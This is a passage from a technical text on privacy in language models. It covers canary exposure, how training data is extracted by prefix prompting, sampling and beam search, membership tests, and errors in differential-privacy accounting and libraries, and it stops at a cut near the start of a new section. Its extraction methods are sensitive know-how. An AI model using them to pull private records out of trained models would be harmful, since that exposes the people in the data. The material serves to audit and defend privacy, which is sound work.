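A membership test can show that a model has retained some trace of a record, but a patient probably cares more about whether anyone can extract her door code from the model. To measure that risk, researchers plant canaries containing random secrets in the training data, then try to recover the secrets from the trained model. Because the secrets are random, researchers know how likely a blind guess is to succeed, which they seldom know for natural text.

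### The exposure of a canary

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure called exposure. The tester takes a sentence with a gap, such as "The random number is ...", fills the gap with a random value and adds the sentence to the training data. After training, the tester ranks every value that could have filled the gap by the probability the model gives to the completed sentence. If R is the set of possible values,

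exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank of the planted value)

In one test, the planted number was 281265017, one of a billion possible nine-digit values. The model gave it a higher probability than any other number, so its rank was 1 and its exposure was log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1) ≈ 29.9 bits, the maximum. The second most likely number, 281265117, differs by one digit and had about one-fifteenth of the probability. If the planted number had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been 19.9 bits. A random planted number that the model has not memorised is equally likely to have any rank, so its exposure is above 1 bit half the time and above 10 bits about one time in a thousand.

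High exposure does not mean that a model will readily output the secret. In this test, the model considered 0 the likeliest first digit, so a user who accepted its top suggestion at each step would have got a wrong number. A better search always extends the most probable partial number first, and on a similar model it found the canary after about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. Across many models, this search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The estimates can exceed the true maximum because they come from a curve fitted to a sample of values.)

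The method also worked on secrets that nobody had planted. Carlini and colleagues trained separate models on the emails of individual Enron employees and recovered three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they tested from those emails.

### Exposure with almost no privacy guarantee

Carlini and colleagues then trained a small model with DP-SGD on financial news that contained a single canary. The table shows some of their results, all at δ = 10⁻⁹. A lower test loss means the model predicts new text better.

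| ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| 10⁹ | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| No DP | 1.17 | 31.0 |

An ε of 10⁹ gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, since e^ε has more than 400 million digits. Yet the canary's exposure fell from 31.0 to 2.8. A canary the model had never seen would score at least 2.8 about one time in seven. With only one canary per model, the experiment rules out strong memorisation but not weak memorisation.

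Carlini and colleagues explain this result by arguing that the proved ε was a loose upper bound. Researchers had lowered it by orders of magnitude without changing the training methods, just by improving the proofs, for instance by assuming that the attacker cannot see the intermediate models. Later audits found the bound tight for attackers with far more power than someone who queries a finished model.

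The noise may also have left enough information about the secret for a membership attack, but far too little to recover a nine-digit number. Clipping probably helped too, although the 2018 experiment did not test it separately. Noor and colleagues later found that clipping alone delayed extraction in some models but did not prevent it.

### Extraction from a prefix

Exposure requires a list of all possible secrets, so it does not suit ordinary passages of text. The usual test for these is discoverable extraction. The tester takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and has it generate 50 more, choosing the most likely token each time. The passage counts as extracted if the output matches the remaining 50 tokens exactly. Google tested VaultGemma this way.

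Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token, can miss text that the model reproduces easily. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The greedy output matched the training text for 36 tokens, but the model ranked the correct 37th token second, and the output diverged from there. Most chatbots choose at random among likely tokens, and when Pythia sampled from its 40 most likely tokens, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage.

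Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a probability. If one query reproduces the passage with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent queries does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows that repeated queries quickly raise the chance of extraction, even when p is small. At p = 16.2%, four queries give a better than even chance and 13 give about 90%.

| Chance per query | 10 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
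|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The tester can calculate p from a single pass over the full 100 tokens instead of running all these queries. The pass gives the model's probability for each token, and multiplying the probabilities of the last 50 gives p. Hayes and colleagues checked this on 250 passages by sampling 1,000 outputs for each, and the results agreed with the formula. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to diffusion language models, using the probability of each token at the step where the model fills it in.

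Repeated queries matter most when an attacker can check the answers, for example by calling a phone number. A thousand queries then give the attacker up to a thousand guesses, which raises the DP limit on extraction by up to a factor of a thousand. For the random six-digit door code at ε = 2, the limit rises from 7 in a million to 7 in a thousand.

Tests that require an exact match can also miss near-verbatim copies. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 1 13B on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy output differed from the book only in ending with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so the standard test would not count it as extracted. When the model sampled from its 40 most likely tokens at each step, it produced the ellipsis version with probability 14.8%, the exact text with probability 14.3% and another very close version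 with probability 6.7%. The chance of an exact or near-verbatim copy was therefore at least 35.8%, more than twice the chance of an exact copy alone.

A target text has too many near-copies to add up all their probabilities. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a search that keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial continuations at each step, with constraints that steer it towards near-copies of the target. The result is a lower bound on the chance of a near-verbatim copy, because the search may miss some of them.

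### What makes a canary easy to detect

Companies that test their models with canaries often report little memorisation, yet outside researchers keep extracting training data from similar models. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to the choice of text. Companies typically plant random tokens, while researchers searching for leaks find the text that models memorise most easily.

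Panda and colleagues built each canary from an ordinary passage followed by a secret of one or two tokens. They compared four kinds of secret: random tokens, the rarest tokens in the data, pairs of tokens that seldom occur together, and new tokens added to the model's vocabulary. They fine-tuned the models without DP on PersonaChat, a set of conversations in which people describe themselves. The table shows the share of canaries that a simple membership attack identified at a 1% false positive rate.

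| Model | Random token | Rarest tokens | Unlikely pair | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.4% | 11.4% | 20.2% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 49.6% | 52.4% | 28.2% |

A new token works well because a language model stores separate weights for each token in its vocabulary. If a token occurs only in canaries, no other text changes its weights, so the canaries' effect stays easy to see. Llama is an exception, although its new-token rate nearly doubled at a higher learning rate.

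The choice of canary also affected tests of private models. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small at ε = 4 in four set-ups. A one-run audit gave an average lower bound on ε of 0.97 when the canaries used new tokens and 0.09 when they used random ones. These audits needed favourable conditions, with each canary taking part in training about a hundred times. In one set-up, the bound fell from 0.84 to 0 when the model was also trained on the text before the secret, which added noise to the attack's measurements. In another test, the audit detected no leakage when each canary took part in training only about once.

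Canaries with new tokens can show what DP-SGD leaks in a bad case, but no patient's note contains such tokens. Mitchell and colleagues looked for canaries that resemble real records and are still easy to detect. They asked Gemma 3 to write internal emails for an energy company around 2000, and raised the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. The emails read normally at a temperature of 0.8 and looked almost random at 3.

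The best temperature depended on the attack. Membership inference on Gemma 3 12B worked best with the strangest emails. For reconstruction, in which the model had to produce a canary's last ten tokens from its first 50, temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 worked best. Purely random tokens worked poorly unless they occurred about 30 times, because the researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. With few added weights, Gemma 3 1B memorised fairly natural text best, and with more it could also memorise stranger text.

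These canaries also revealed leakage in a model trained with very little DP noise. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on data that contained each canary once, with a noise multiplier of 1/256, until it predicted new emails as well as a model trained without DP. The proved limit on μ was about 13,000, or 572 under a more realistic assumption about how often each record took part in training, compared with 1.67 for Gaussian noise at ε = 8. Only the synthetic emails gave a measured μ above 1.35, the level at which an attack finds 75% of members with 25% false positives, and even their measured μ was far below the proved limit. Tests with random tokens, templates or real emails would have missed this leakage. The random number in the 2018 experiment may also have understated how much a model trained with almost no noise retains.

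A canary must also be hard to guess for its recovery to count as evidence of leakage. Che and colleagues tested this on Pythia-410m at ε = 4, where their condition for a 10% risk requires about 9.1 bits of min-entropy. Guesses made without the fine-tuned model recovered 32% of the canaries below that threshold and none of the 39 above it. An improbable canary can still have low min-entropy, which depends on the most likely text that could have filled the gap rather than the text the tester drew. In one set of 240 canaries, 140 looked improbable enough but were below the threshold.

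### Secrets that the model can copy

Many fine-tuning tasks train a model to produce an output from an input. If a secret appears in both, the model can learn to copy it and has little need to memorise it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B without DP to classify questions from bank customers. They added 64 canaries, each with an invented customer name and a random four-digit reference that the model had to include in its answer. For some models the reference also appeared in the question, while for others the word "redacted" replaced it there.

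The researchers then tested all the models with the reference hidden. With 10,000 possible references, the maximum exposure is 13.29. The median exposure reached this maximum within 16 repetitions for models trained with the reference redacted, but was below 1.2 after 64 repetitions for models trained with it visible. The models trained with it visible had learned to copy the reference from the question, and when the researchers put a different number there, the models repeated the new number every time.

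The same happened with screenshots. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, median exposure was only 1.39 after 128 repetitions with a visible code, but reached its maximum after four repetitions with a redacted one. Codes written in binary in the input gave intermediate results for up to 16 repetitions. The model could in principle have decoded them, but decoding is harder than copying.

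A model can therefore look safe simply because its canaries test the wrong task. A model that a hospital fine-tunes to summarise notes can copy the patient's name from its input, but one fine-tuned to write notes from diagnosis codes can produce the right name only by memorising it. Canaries designed for the first model would be a poor test of the second. A model could likewise reproduce Noor and colleagues' planted secrets only by memorising them, since the text before each email address or phone number did not contain it.

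Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the same canary's exposure can vary with when it appears in training. With a constant learning rate, canaries that appeared eight times in the first fifth of training had a median exposure of 3.7, while those in the last fifth reached the maximum of 13.29. With a learning rate that declined during training, the early canaries had the higher exposure, 8.8 compared with 1.3 for the late ones, probably because late examples then changed the model very little.

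A canary's exposure also depends on how often other canaries appear. References that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary appeared four times, but reached the maximum when other canaries appeared more often. A tester who plants canaries at many frequencies in one model, to save on training runs, could therefore overestimate how easily the model memorises a secret that occurs four times.

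### Synthetic text from a private dataset

A hospital could withhold its fine-tuned model and publish only synthetic notes generated by it. If the hospital trained the model with DP, the notes carry the same guarantee, because generating them is post-processing. Mitchell and colleagues trained a second model on synthetic text from a model trained without DP, and found that such text can reveal which records were in the original model's training data even if it contains no copied passages.

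A model trained on ten copies of each canary generated 100,000 emails. The second model detected far more leakage in these emails than an older method that uses a simple table of how often one token follows another.

The attack could also complete some canaries, even though the second model had learned about them only through the generated emails. Canaries written at a temperature of 0.8 were the easiest to reconstruct. Removing copied sentences is therefore not enough to make synthetic text safe.

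Even so, withholding the model gave every type of canary considerable protection. The experiment does not show how the risk changes with the amount of text released, because the researchers always generated the same number of emails. Canaries also made up 6.4% of the training data, which helped produce measurable leakage but is far more than a company would want in its product.

### When tests disagree

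A membership score that takes little compute might help testers find the secrets that attackers could extract. Noor and colleagues tested this on the planted email addresses and phone numbers from their repetition study. For each score, they calculated how often an extracted secret scored higher than one the attacker had failed to extract. The result would be 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one.

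Across all models trained without noise, the result was 69% for both exposure and a score based on the model's error, but only 54% for a recent membership attack that compares short stretches of text. In a separate test with different training settings, the same attack had distinguished training records from other records almost perfectly for several models. It could detect that a secret had influenced the model, but could not predict whether the model would reveal it.

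Both kinds of test have mostly found nothing in models trained with DP-SGD. In Noor and colleagues' runs at ε = 5, the attacker extracted nothing, and the gap in error between planted and unplanted secrets almost disappeared, falling from 0.64 to −0.006 for Gemma 2 2B. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m with DP in 28 settings and found no measurable memorisation in any of them, even with eight copies of a canary. No extraction attempt succeeded either. These experiments used fairly small models and known attacks, so they do not rule out rare leaks.

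In general, however, the tests can disagree completely. Che and colleagues describe a model that narrows down the candidates for each token of a secret without identifying the right one. A loss-based test, which measures the model's error on the record, would show a leak in such a model, but an attacker could hardly use it.

Conversely, a loss-based test can miss a leak because it looks only at the model's predictions along the record's own text. A model can reveal a secret in full in some other context while those predictions look as if it had never been trained on the record. Che and colleagues confirmed both kinds of disagreement in real language models, and none of the tests they tried found every planted leak. Extraction tests that prompt only with the opening of a record can also miss leaks that appear in other contexts, as can some checks that a model has forgotten deleted text.

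A membership test is more informative than an extraction test when the secret is easy to guess, because a successful extraction is then weak evidence of memorisation. If the secret is hard to guess, the tester has to attempt extraction as well, because a membership test that finds nothing does not show that the secret is safe. A DP guarantee limits the risk of both membership inference and extraction.

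### Text that the model never saw

Recovering a random canary is strong evidence of memorisation because a blind guess would almost certainly fail. Correctly completing natural text is weaker evidence. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch (*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, 2025). For each model, they collected 50-token sequences whose second half it could complete from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

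Most of these sequences were still partly present in the data, either as near-copies that differed by a few tokens or as shorter fragments. The rest were predictable, such as text that counts upwards or follows another simple pattern. When the researchers also deleted passages that only partly matched, the share fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on the open model OLMo-2-1B and found that many of the sequences the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate.

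The 40% figure applies only to sequences that a model had already completed once, so it does not mean that models can complete 40% of unseen text. But it shows that a word-for-word completion may not depend on an exact copy in the training data. Liu and colleagues also assembled fine-tuning data that made a model complete a chosen passage, although the data contained no long stretch of it.

Completion means that a model produces the expected text, while extraction also requires proof that the text was in the training data. Even that proof does not show that a particular record leaked, because near-copies elsewhere in the data might have let the model complete the text without that record.

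## Errors and gaps in privacy accounting

Privacy accounting turns the noise level, sampling rate and number of steps into a total ε and δ. The stated guarantee holds only if the training code did what the calculation assumes. Otherwise, the true ε can be several times the stated one. A correct ε can overstate the leakage, because the standard calculation covers an attacker who sees every step of training, while most attackers see only the finished model.

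### Adding up the privacy loss

When several private procedures use the same data, their ε values add up, so a hundred steps with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 10. This rule is too pessimistic, because it assumes the most revealing outcome at every step. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability with the record divided by its probability without it. Some outcomes make the record's presence look more likely and others make it look less likely, so over many steps the losses partly cancel out. The advanced composition theorem uses this. For k steps, Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, give it as

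total ε = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

At δ = 10⁻⁵, the total for the hundred steps falls from 10 to 5.9.

Random sampling lowers the total further. If each record enters a batch with probability q, most steps do not use it, and the attacker does not know which ones did. A step that would have a privacy loss of ε₀ for a record certain to be in the batch then has an ε of only

ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1))

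With ε₀ = 1 and q = 1%, that is 0.017. Researchers call this effect amplification by subsampling.

Both results start from the ε and δ of a single step and ignore the shape of the noise. Abadi and colleagues obtained much lower totals with a method they called the moments accountant. For a range of values λ, it tracks

α(λ) = ln E[exp(λ × privacy loss)]

Upper limits on these quantities add up over the training steps. If α(λ) is the summed limit, then for any chosen ε the whole training run satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, with δ equal to the smallest value of exp(α(λ) − λε) over all λ. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) turned the idea into a separate privacy definition, with a similar conversion to ε and δ.

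Converting a Rényi guarantee to (ε, δ) loses information. For a record that takes part in exactly 100 known steps with σ = 4, the usual conversion gives ε ≈ 15.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, while the exact value for Gaussian noise is about 13.2. Newer software avoids most of this error with privacy-loss-distribution (PLD) accounting, which stores the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss and combines the distributions numerically.

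The choice of accounting method can greatly change the computed privacy loss ε. The table uses the settings from Abadi and colleagues' example: batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Calculation | Total ε |
|---|---|
| Adding up the ε of every step | about 220 |
| Advanced composition | 9.34 |
| Moments accountant | 1.26 |

All three rows describe the same training run, so the model leaks equally in each. A better calculation proves a stronger privacy guarantee but doesn't make the model more private. Developers often use the improvement to add less noise at the same ε, which does change leakage. Jayaraman and Evans attacked models trained under several definitions of DP and found that models leaked more under the definitions that allowed less noise.

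### Shuffled batches

The figure of 1.26 depends on Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size. Shuffling is faster because the computer can read the data in order, and because chips and compilers work best with batches of a fixed size. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that they shuffled the data but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Many later papers did the same.

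Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that ε can be much larger with shuffling than with Poisson sampling. For one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Poisson sampling gives an ε of at most 3.43 by Rényi accounting and at most 1.96 by PLD accounting. With shuffling, the true ε is above 10.99. A fixed order that the attacker knows gives 11.0, so shuffling adds almost no protection at this noise level. An observer who starts at even odds on whether an example was in the training data could reach about 7 to one under the PLD guarantee for Poisson sampling, and about 59,000 to one if the data was shuffled instead. With more noise (σ = 1.3), both values of ε are small, but the one for shuffling is still at least eight times the one for Poisson sampling.

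The extra leakage under shuffling comes partly from the other records. Suppose they all push the model in the same direction. When batches have a fixed size, the batch containing the target has one fewer of these records than the rest, so its total is slightly different, which helps an attacker work out which batch to examine. Under Poisson sampling, an attacker can learn nothing about the target's placement from that of the other records, and the target has a 37% chance of being left out of the whole pass. For large enough ε, however, δ is smaller under shuffling than under Poisson sampling.

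*Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) points out that this analysis covered only a single pass. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), Annamalai, Balle and colleagues audited longer training with the settings of two well-known papers, one on image classifiers and one on language models. The first paper states that its models used shuffling. The second does not mention shuffling, but its code uses a standard data loader that shuffles. About two-thirds of the 101 combinations of noise, batch size and training length leaked substantially more than the stated ε allows. The table shows the largest gap for four of the datasets.

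| Dataset | Stated ε | Audited lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (photographs of places) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| MNLI (logical relations between sentences) | 3.00 | 12.73 |

These audits simulated the noisy sums with the published settings and did not attack the published models. The simulated attacker also controlled the contributions of all other records. Annamalai and colleagues tested real networks by training small classifiers on Fashion-MNIST at a stated ε of 1. When the attacker could insert one gradient into most batches, the lower bound on ε was 3.46 with batches of 100 images and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. When a weaker attacker could insert only the target's own gradient, the lower bound never exceeded the stated ε. The guarantee is still broken, since DP has to hold against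 the strongest attacker, but there is no evidence that ordinary attackers can exploit the gap.

Some programs shuffle even less thoroughly, either by shuffling only within a small buffer or by forming the batches first and then shuffling their order. At a stated ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of at least 0.29 for the first method and 1.00 for the second. They found such code in 2.6% of the public repositories of ordinary training code they searched. A developer who adds clipping and noise to this code will also understate ε.

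A developer can fix the mismatch by changing either the sampling or the stated ε. *VaultGemma* shows that sampling very close to Poisson is feasible even for a large training run, with padding taking up less than 2% of each batch. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, many large-scale implementations use shuffling because it is more efficient. A developer who shuffles can calculate ε as if the order were fixed and known, because Chua and colleagues proved that shuffling is at least as private as a fixed order. In the example with σ = 4, each record would take part in 100 steps and ε would be about 13.2 instead of 1.26.

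### The privacy cost of tuning

Before the final training run, developers usually try many values for settings (hyperparameters) such as the learning rate and clipping threshold. Each trial uses the private data, but many papers report only the ε of a single run.

Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, constructed a case in which the chosen setting alone leaks information about the training data. They trained a simple classifier without DP on 40 artificial points and varied one setting. Accuracy fell as they raised the setting, but after they added eight outliers, accuracy peaked when the setting was about 8. Anyone who learnt which value the developer had chosen could tell whether the outliers were in the data. Eight outliers among 48 points are an extreme case, and one patient among a million would rarely change the best learning rate. But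 a developer who tunes without DP and then trains once with DP has no proof that the chosen settings don't leak information about individual records.

Making every trial private limits the leakage, although the total can still be high. If a developer runs m trials, each with privacy parameter ε, and publishes the best model, the worst-case total is mε. Suppose one record makes a poor result e^ε times as likely in each trial. The best of m models is poor only if all of them are, so the record makes that outcome e^(mε) times as likely. Ten trials at ε = 1 could therefore have a total ε of 10.

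The remedy is to draw the number of trials at random and keep it secret. There is then always a reasonable chance that the developer ran only one trial, so a poor final model is weaker evidence about the record. For δ = 0, Liu and Talwar had shown that one way of drawing the number reduces the total to 3ε. Papernot and Steinke found another that reduces it to 2ε, however many trials the developer expects to run. However, the draw may allow only one or two trials, which may miss the good settings. In a search for the best learning rate on MNIST, a distribution that rarely produces such small numbers gave the best accuracy for a given total ε.

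Doubling or tripling ε substantially weakens the privacy guarantee. *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2023) reduced the increase by tuning on a random subset of the data and extrapolating the best settings to the full dataset. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) still gives two to three times the ε of a single run as the likely best case for choosing among private models.

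Tuning may leak much less than the general bound allows. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used an artificial procedure to prove that no tighter bound holds for every private algorithm. But when they audited the tuning of DP-SGD, their most realistic attacker learnt hardly anything beyond what a single run reveals. Even with their strongest attacker, the measured leakage was well below the general bound, and they proved a tighter bound for DP-SGD. These findings apply only when every trial is private, so they don't justify tuning without DP.

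Tuning can also increase leakage without changing ε. Developers usually fix ε and look for the most accurate model, which tends to favour larger batches, higher learning rates and more steps. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) found that these choices also increased measured leakage. It recommends setting limits on both ε and measured leakage, and tuning within both limits.

### Errors in the code

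In 2022, a new training method called backpropagation clipping seemed to be about 30 times better than the state of the art. Its published code trained a classifier for handwritten digits to 98.9% accuracy with a claimed ε of 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, tested the claim with a mislabelled image that had a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models on the standard dataset and 100,000 on the same dataset plus this image. They guessed that the image was in a model's training data whenever the model's error on it was below a chosen threshold.

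The guess was "present" for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. If ε were 0.21, the first number would be at most about 1.2 times the second, apart from chance and δ, but it was 28 times as large. Even after a very cautious allowance for chance, the true ε was above 2.79. The claim is therefore practically certain to be false, and disproving it did not require an unusual dataset. Tramèr and colleagues note that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to disprove the claim with 99% confidence.

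The code miscalculated how much noise to add. DP-SGD adds noise in proportion to the most that one record can contribute. The code averaged the error over each batch of 4,096 images, and the programmers assumed that this made each image's maximum contribution 4,096 times smaller. But the code clipped each contribution after the averaging, so an image could still contribute the full amount, and the noise was too small by a factor of 4,096. The method's developers accepted the finding and increased the noise, which made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar mistakes in other projects. They suggest a simple check that the total gradient of a batch is never longer than the batch size times the claimed maximum for one record, which would have caught this mistake.

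Random number generation can also introduce errors. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* cites a correction to a DP example for JAX, Google's numerical software. The example had reused the key that determines its random numbers. Two draws with the same key give the same noise, so an attacker may be able to cancel it by subtracting one result from the other. The paper's audit runs during training, works with common DP libraries, and roughly doubles the computation.

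Training thousands of models is a slow way to look for such mistakes, and a failed audit does not show which line of code is wrong. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that runs the code on a dataset and records the output of every noisy step. It then runs the code on a neighbouring dataset while forcing the noisy steps to return the recorded outputs. Any value that is meant to depend only on those outputs should be identical in both runs. If it differs, data has reached it without passing through a noisy step. The test also checks whether the input to each noisy step changed by more than the maximum the programmer declared.

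Cebere and colleagues applied the test to 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 violations. Most concerned tools for statistics or synthetic data:

- SmartNoise limited extreme values in a copy of the data, then calculated a result from the original.
- Diffprivlib used only the lower limit of a variable's range when it set the noise for linear regression, although the upper limit can be larger.
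- Synthcity could set its noise to zero for certain settings.
- The MOSTLY AI engine ran two private calculations on the same column but counted only one, so the true cost could be 2ε.

Opacus, the main DP library for PyTorch, was the only DP-SGD library with a reported violation. It uses the exact number of training records to set the expected batch size. That number is private when neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record. The leak matters mainly for small datasets. Somebody had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier. The test found no violations in JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy, OpenDP or the Google tool it covered.

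Some errors make a guarantee weaker than it needs to be. In SmartNoise SQL, a missing logarithm made one formula so pessimistic that the software always fell back on a looser bound. A library that passes the test may still contain errors, since the test covers only the datasets and program paths that somebody tries. Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the faulty ones may contain more.

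### Noise with limited precision

The proofs treat Gaussian noise as a number with unlimited digits, but a computer can store only finitely many values. As an exaggerated example, suppose the noise is always a multiple of 0.25, and the sum it should hide is 1.0 without a patient's note and 1.1 with it. A noisy result of 2.35 is possible only if the note was in the data. The ratio of this result's probabilities with and without the note is infinite, so no finite ε satisfies the privacy guarantee when δ = 0.

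The gaps between real floating-point numbers are far smaller, but the last digits of a noisy sum can reveal the data in the same way. Cebere and colleagues list floating-point flaws among the known causes of broken guarantees. A standard remedy is to round the sum to a fixed grid and then add noise from the same grid, so that neighbouring datasets can produce the same values. An attacker needs the exact noisy sums to exploit the flaw directly. Someone with only the trained network sees thousands of sums merged and rounded, which probably makes the attack much harder, but the privacy proof still does not apply.

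If a record's gradient is infinitely long, the clipping formula divides infinity by infinity, which gives "not a number" (NaN). Anything added to NaN also becomes NaN, so a single record can ruin the model and reveal its presence. Many programs don't catch such values because any comparison with NaN counts as false, so the check for overlong gradients never triggers. Of the libraries that Cebere and colleagues tested for this, only Google's handled such inputs correctly every time.

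### Comparing values of ε

Values of ε are not directly comparable if they use different definitions of neighbouring datasets. Replacing a record can change the sum of clipped gradients by 2C, twice as much as adding or removing one, so Annamalai and colleagues note that a guarantee for replacement typically needs about twice the noise for the same ε. For a single release with Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise that gives ε = 8 under the add-or-remove definition gives ε of about 19 under the replace-one definition.

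Neither definition suits every method. Shuffling into equal batches requires a fixed number of records, which rules out removing one. Researchers therefore often replace the record with a blank whose gradient is zero. Under this zero-out definition, the sum changes by at most C, as it does with removal, but the dataset stays the same size. Chua and colleagues and Annamalai and colleagues used it to compare shuffling fairly with Poisson sampling, and VaultGemma's guarantee also uses it.

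Mixing definitions within one program is a more serious error, because the total may not be a valid guarantee under any of them. Cebere and colleagues found that unclear definitions repeatedly caused problems. They recommend that accounting software require users to choose a definition, as Google's library does.

### Releasing only the final model

Standard accounting assumes the attacker sees every noisy gradient sum, although a hospital normally publishes only the finished model. Hiding the earlier steps can help, but may not always do so. If a patient's note affects only the first of 100 steps, an attacker who sees that step faces noise of σC. The final weights also contain noise from the other 99 steps, and if the updates simply add up, the total noise is ten times as large.

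Later steps add noise, but the first update also changes the gradients that all the other records produce in those steps. If the loss function is convex (has a single valley), training with a suitable learning rate tends to bring two slightly different models closer together. For convex losses that meet some further conditions, there are proofs that the ε of the final model stops growing after a certain number of steps. The loss function of a neural network has many valleys, and a small early difference can send training into a different one. Later steps may then increase a record's effect on the model instead of hiding it.

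Cebere and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Annamalai showing that, for some non-convex loss functions, the final model alone leaks as much as the whole sequence of steps. Hiding the steps therefore can't improve the privacy guarantee for non-convex losses in general. It also fails to help in a simpler case. Suppose a record takes part in all of 100 steps with σ = 4, and its gradient has length C and the same direction every time. In the final weights, its contributions add up to 100C, while the noise adds up to a standard deviation of 4C × √100 = 40C. The ratio is 2.5, which corresponds to ε ≈ 13.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An attacker who sees all 100 steps can do no better than one who sees only the final weights, because the sum already contains all the useful evidence.

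Such cases limit what anyone can prove for all models, but they don't show that a typical network leaks this much. When Annamalai and De Cristofaro audited final models, the measured ε stayed below the proved ε even with starting weights chosen to help the attacker, so hiding the training steps may give some protection.

*Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (2026) reports a Rényi calculation that gives a lower ε than "lossless" methods, such as PLD accounting, in most of the settings it compares. The advantage generally grows with the number of steps. PLD accounting is already essentially exact for an attacker who sees every step of ordinary DP-SGD, so a lower ε can be valid only under narrower assumptions about the attacker or the training. A hospital using such a figure has to check that those assumptions hold for its own model.

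### Choosing and reporting ε

No accepted rule determines how large ε may be. Jayaraman and Evans found in 2019 that developers of complex models tended to choose whatever value gave acceptable accuracy. One early system needed an ε proportional to the number of weights in the network, which could be in the millions. More recent values are lower. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) lists leading results for image classifiers with ε between 1 and 8.

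Even within that range, a smaller ε may have little to do with a better privacy method. In the list, one CIFAR-10 classifier has 66.2% accuracy at ε = 7.53 and another has 96.7% at ε = 1, but the second started from a network trained on more than a million other photographs. The random noise also makes accuracy vary between runs, and some papers report only one run. When Bao and Bindschaedler retested 11 published techniques, all worked in their original settings, but only seven fully achieved the claimed improvement on other datasets or models. If a developer repeats the training and publishes the most accurate model, that selection adds to the privacy loss.

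ε can also be too large to guarantee much privacy, even when the code and accounting are correct. At ε = 10, adding a patient's note to the training data can raise the chance that the model reveals her diagnosis from 0.01% to 99.995%.

NIST's 2025 guidelines (SP 800-226) treat ε as only one part of a privacy guarantee. Its value also depends on the unit of protection, on whether the software implements the mathematics correctly, and on how securely the organisation stores the raw data. The hospital could report, for example, that its model has ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁸, that one record means all the notes of one patient, and that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one such record. It should add that it used Poisson sampling and PLD accounting, that the total ε includes all tuning runs, and that the guarantee covers an attacker who sees every step. If it also publishes the noise multiplier,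 sampling rate and number of steps for every run, outsiders can check the total and recalculate it under another definition.

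## Leakage from data the guarantee does not cover

A correct ε covers only the records that went through private training, and only what the trained weights reveal about them. When a hospital fine-tunes a language model with DP-SGD, a patient's note can still leak by other routes. The company that pretrained the model may have collected the note from the web, a deduplication program may have compared it with other notes, or a chatbot may fetch it from a database to answer a question. The table follows a note through such a system.

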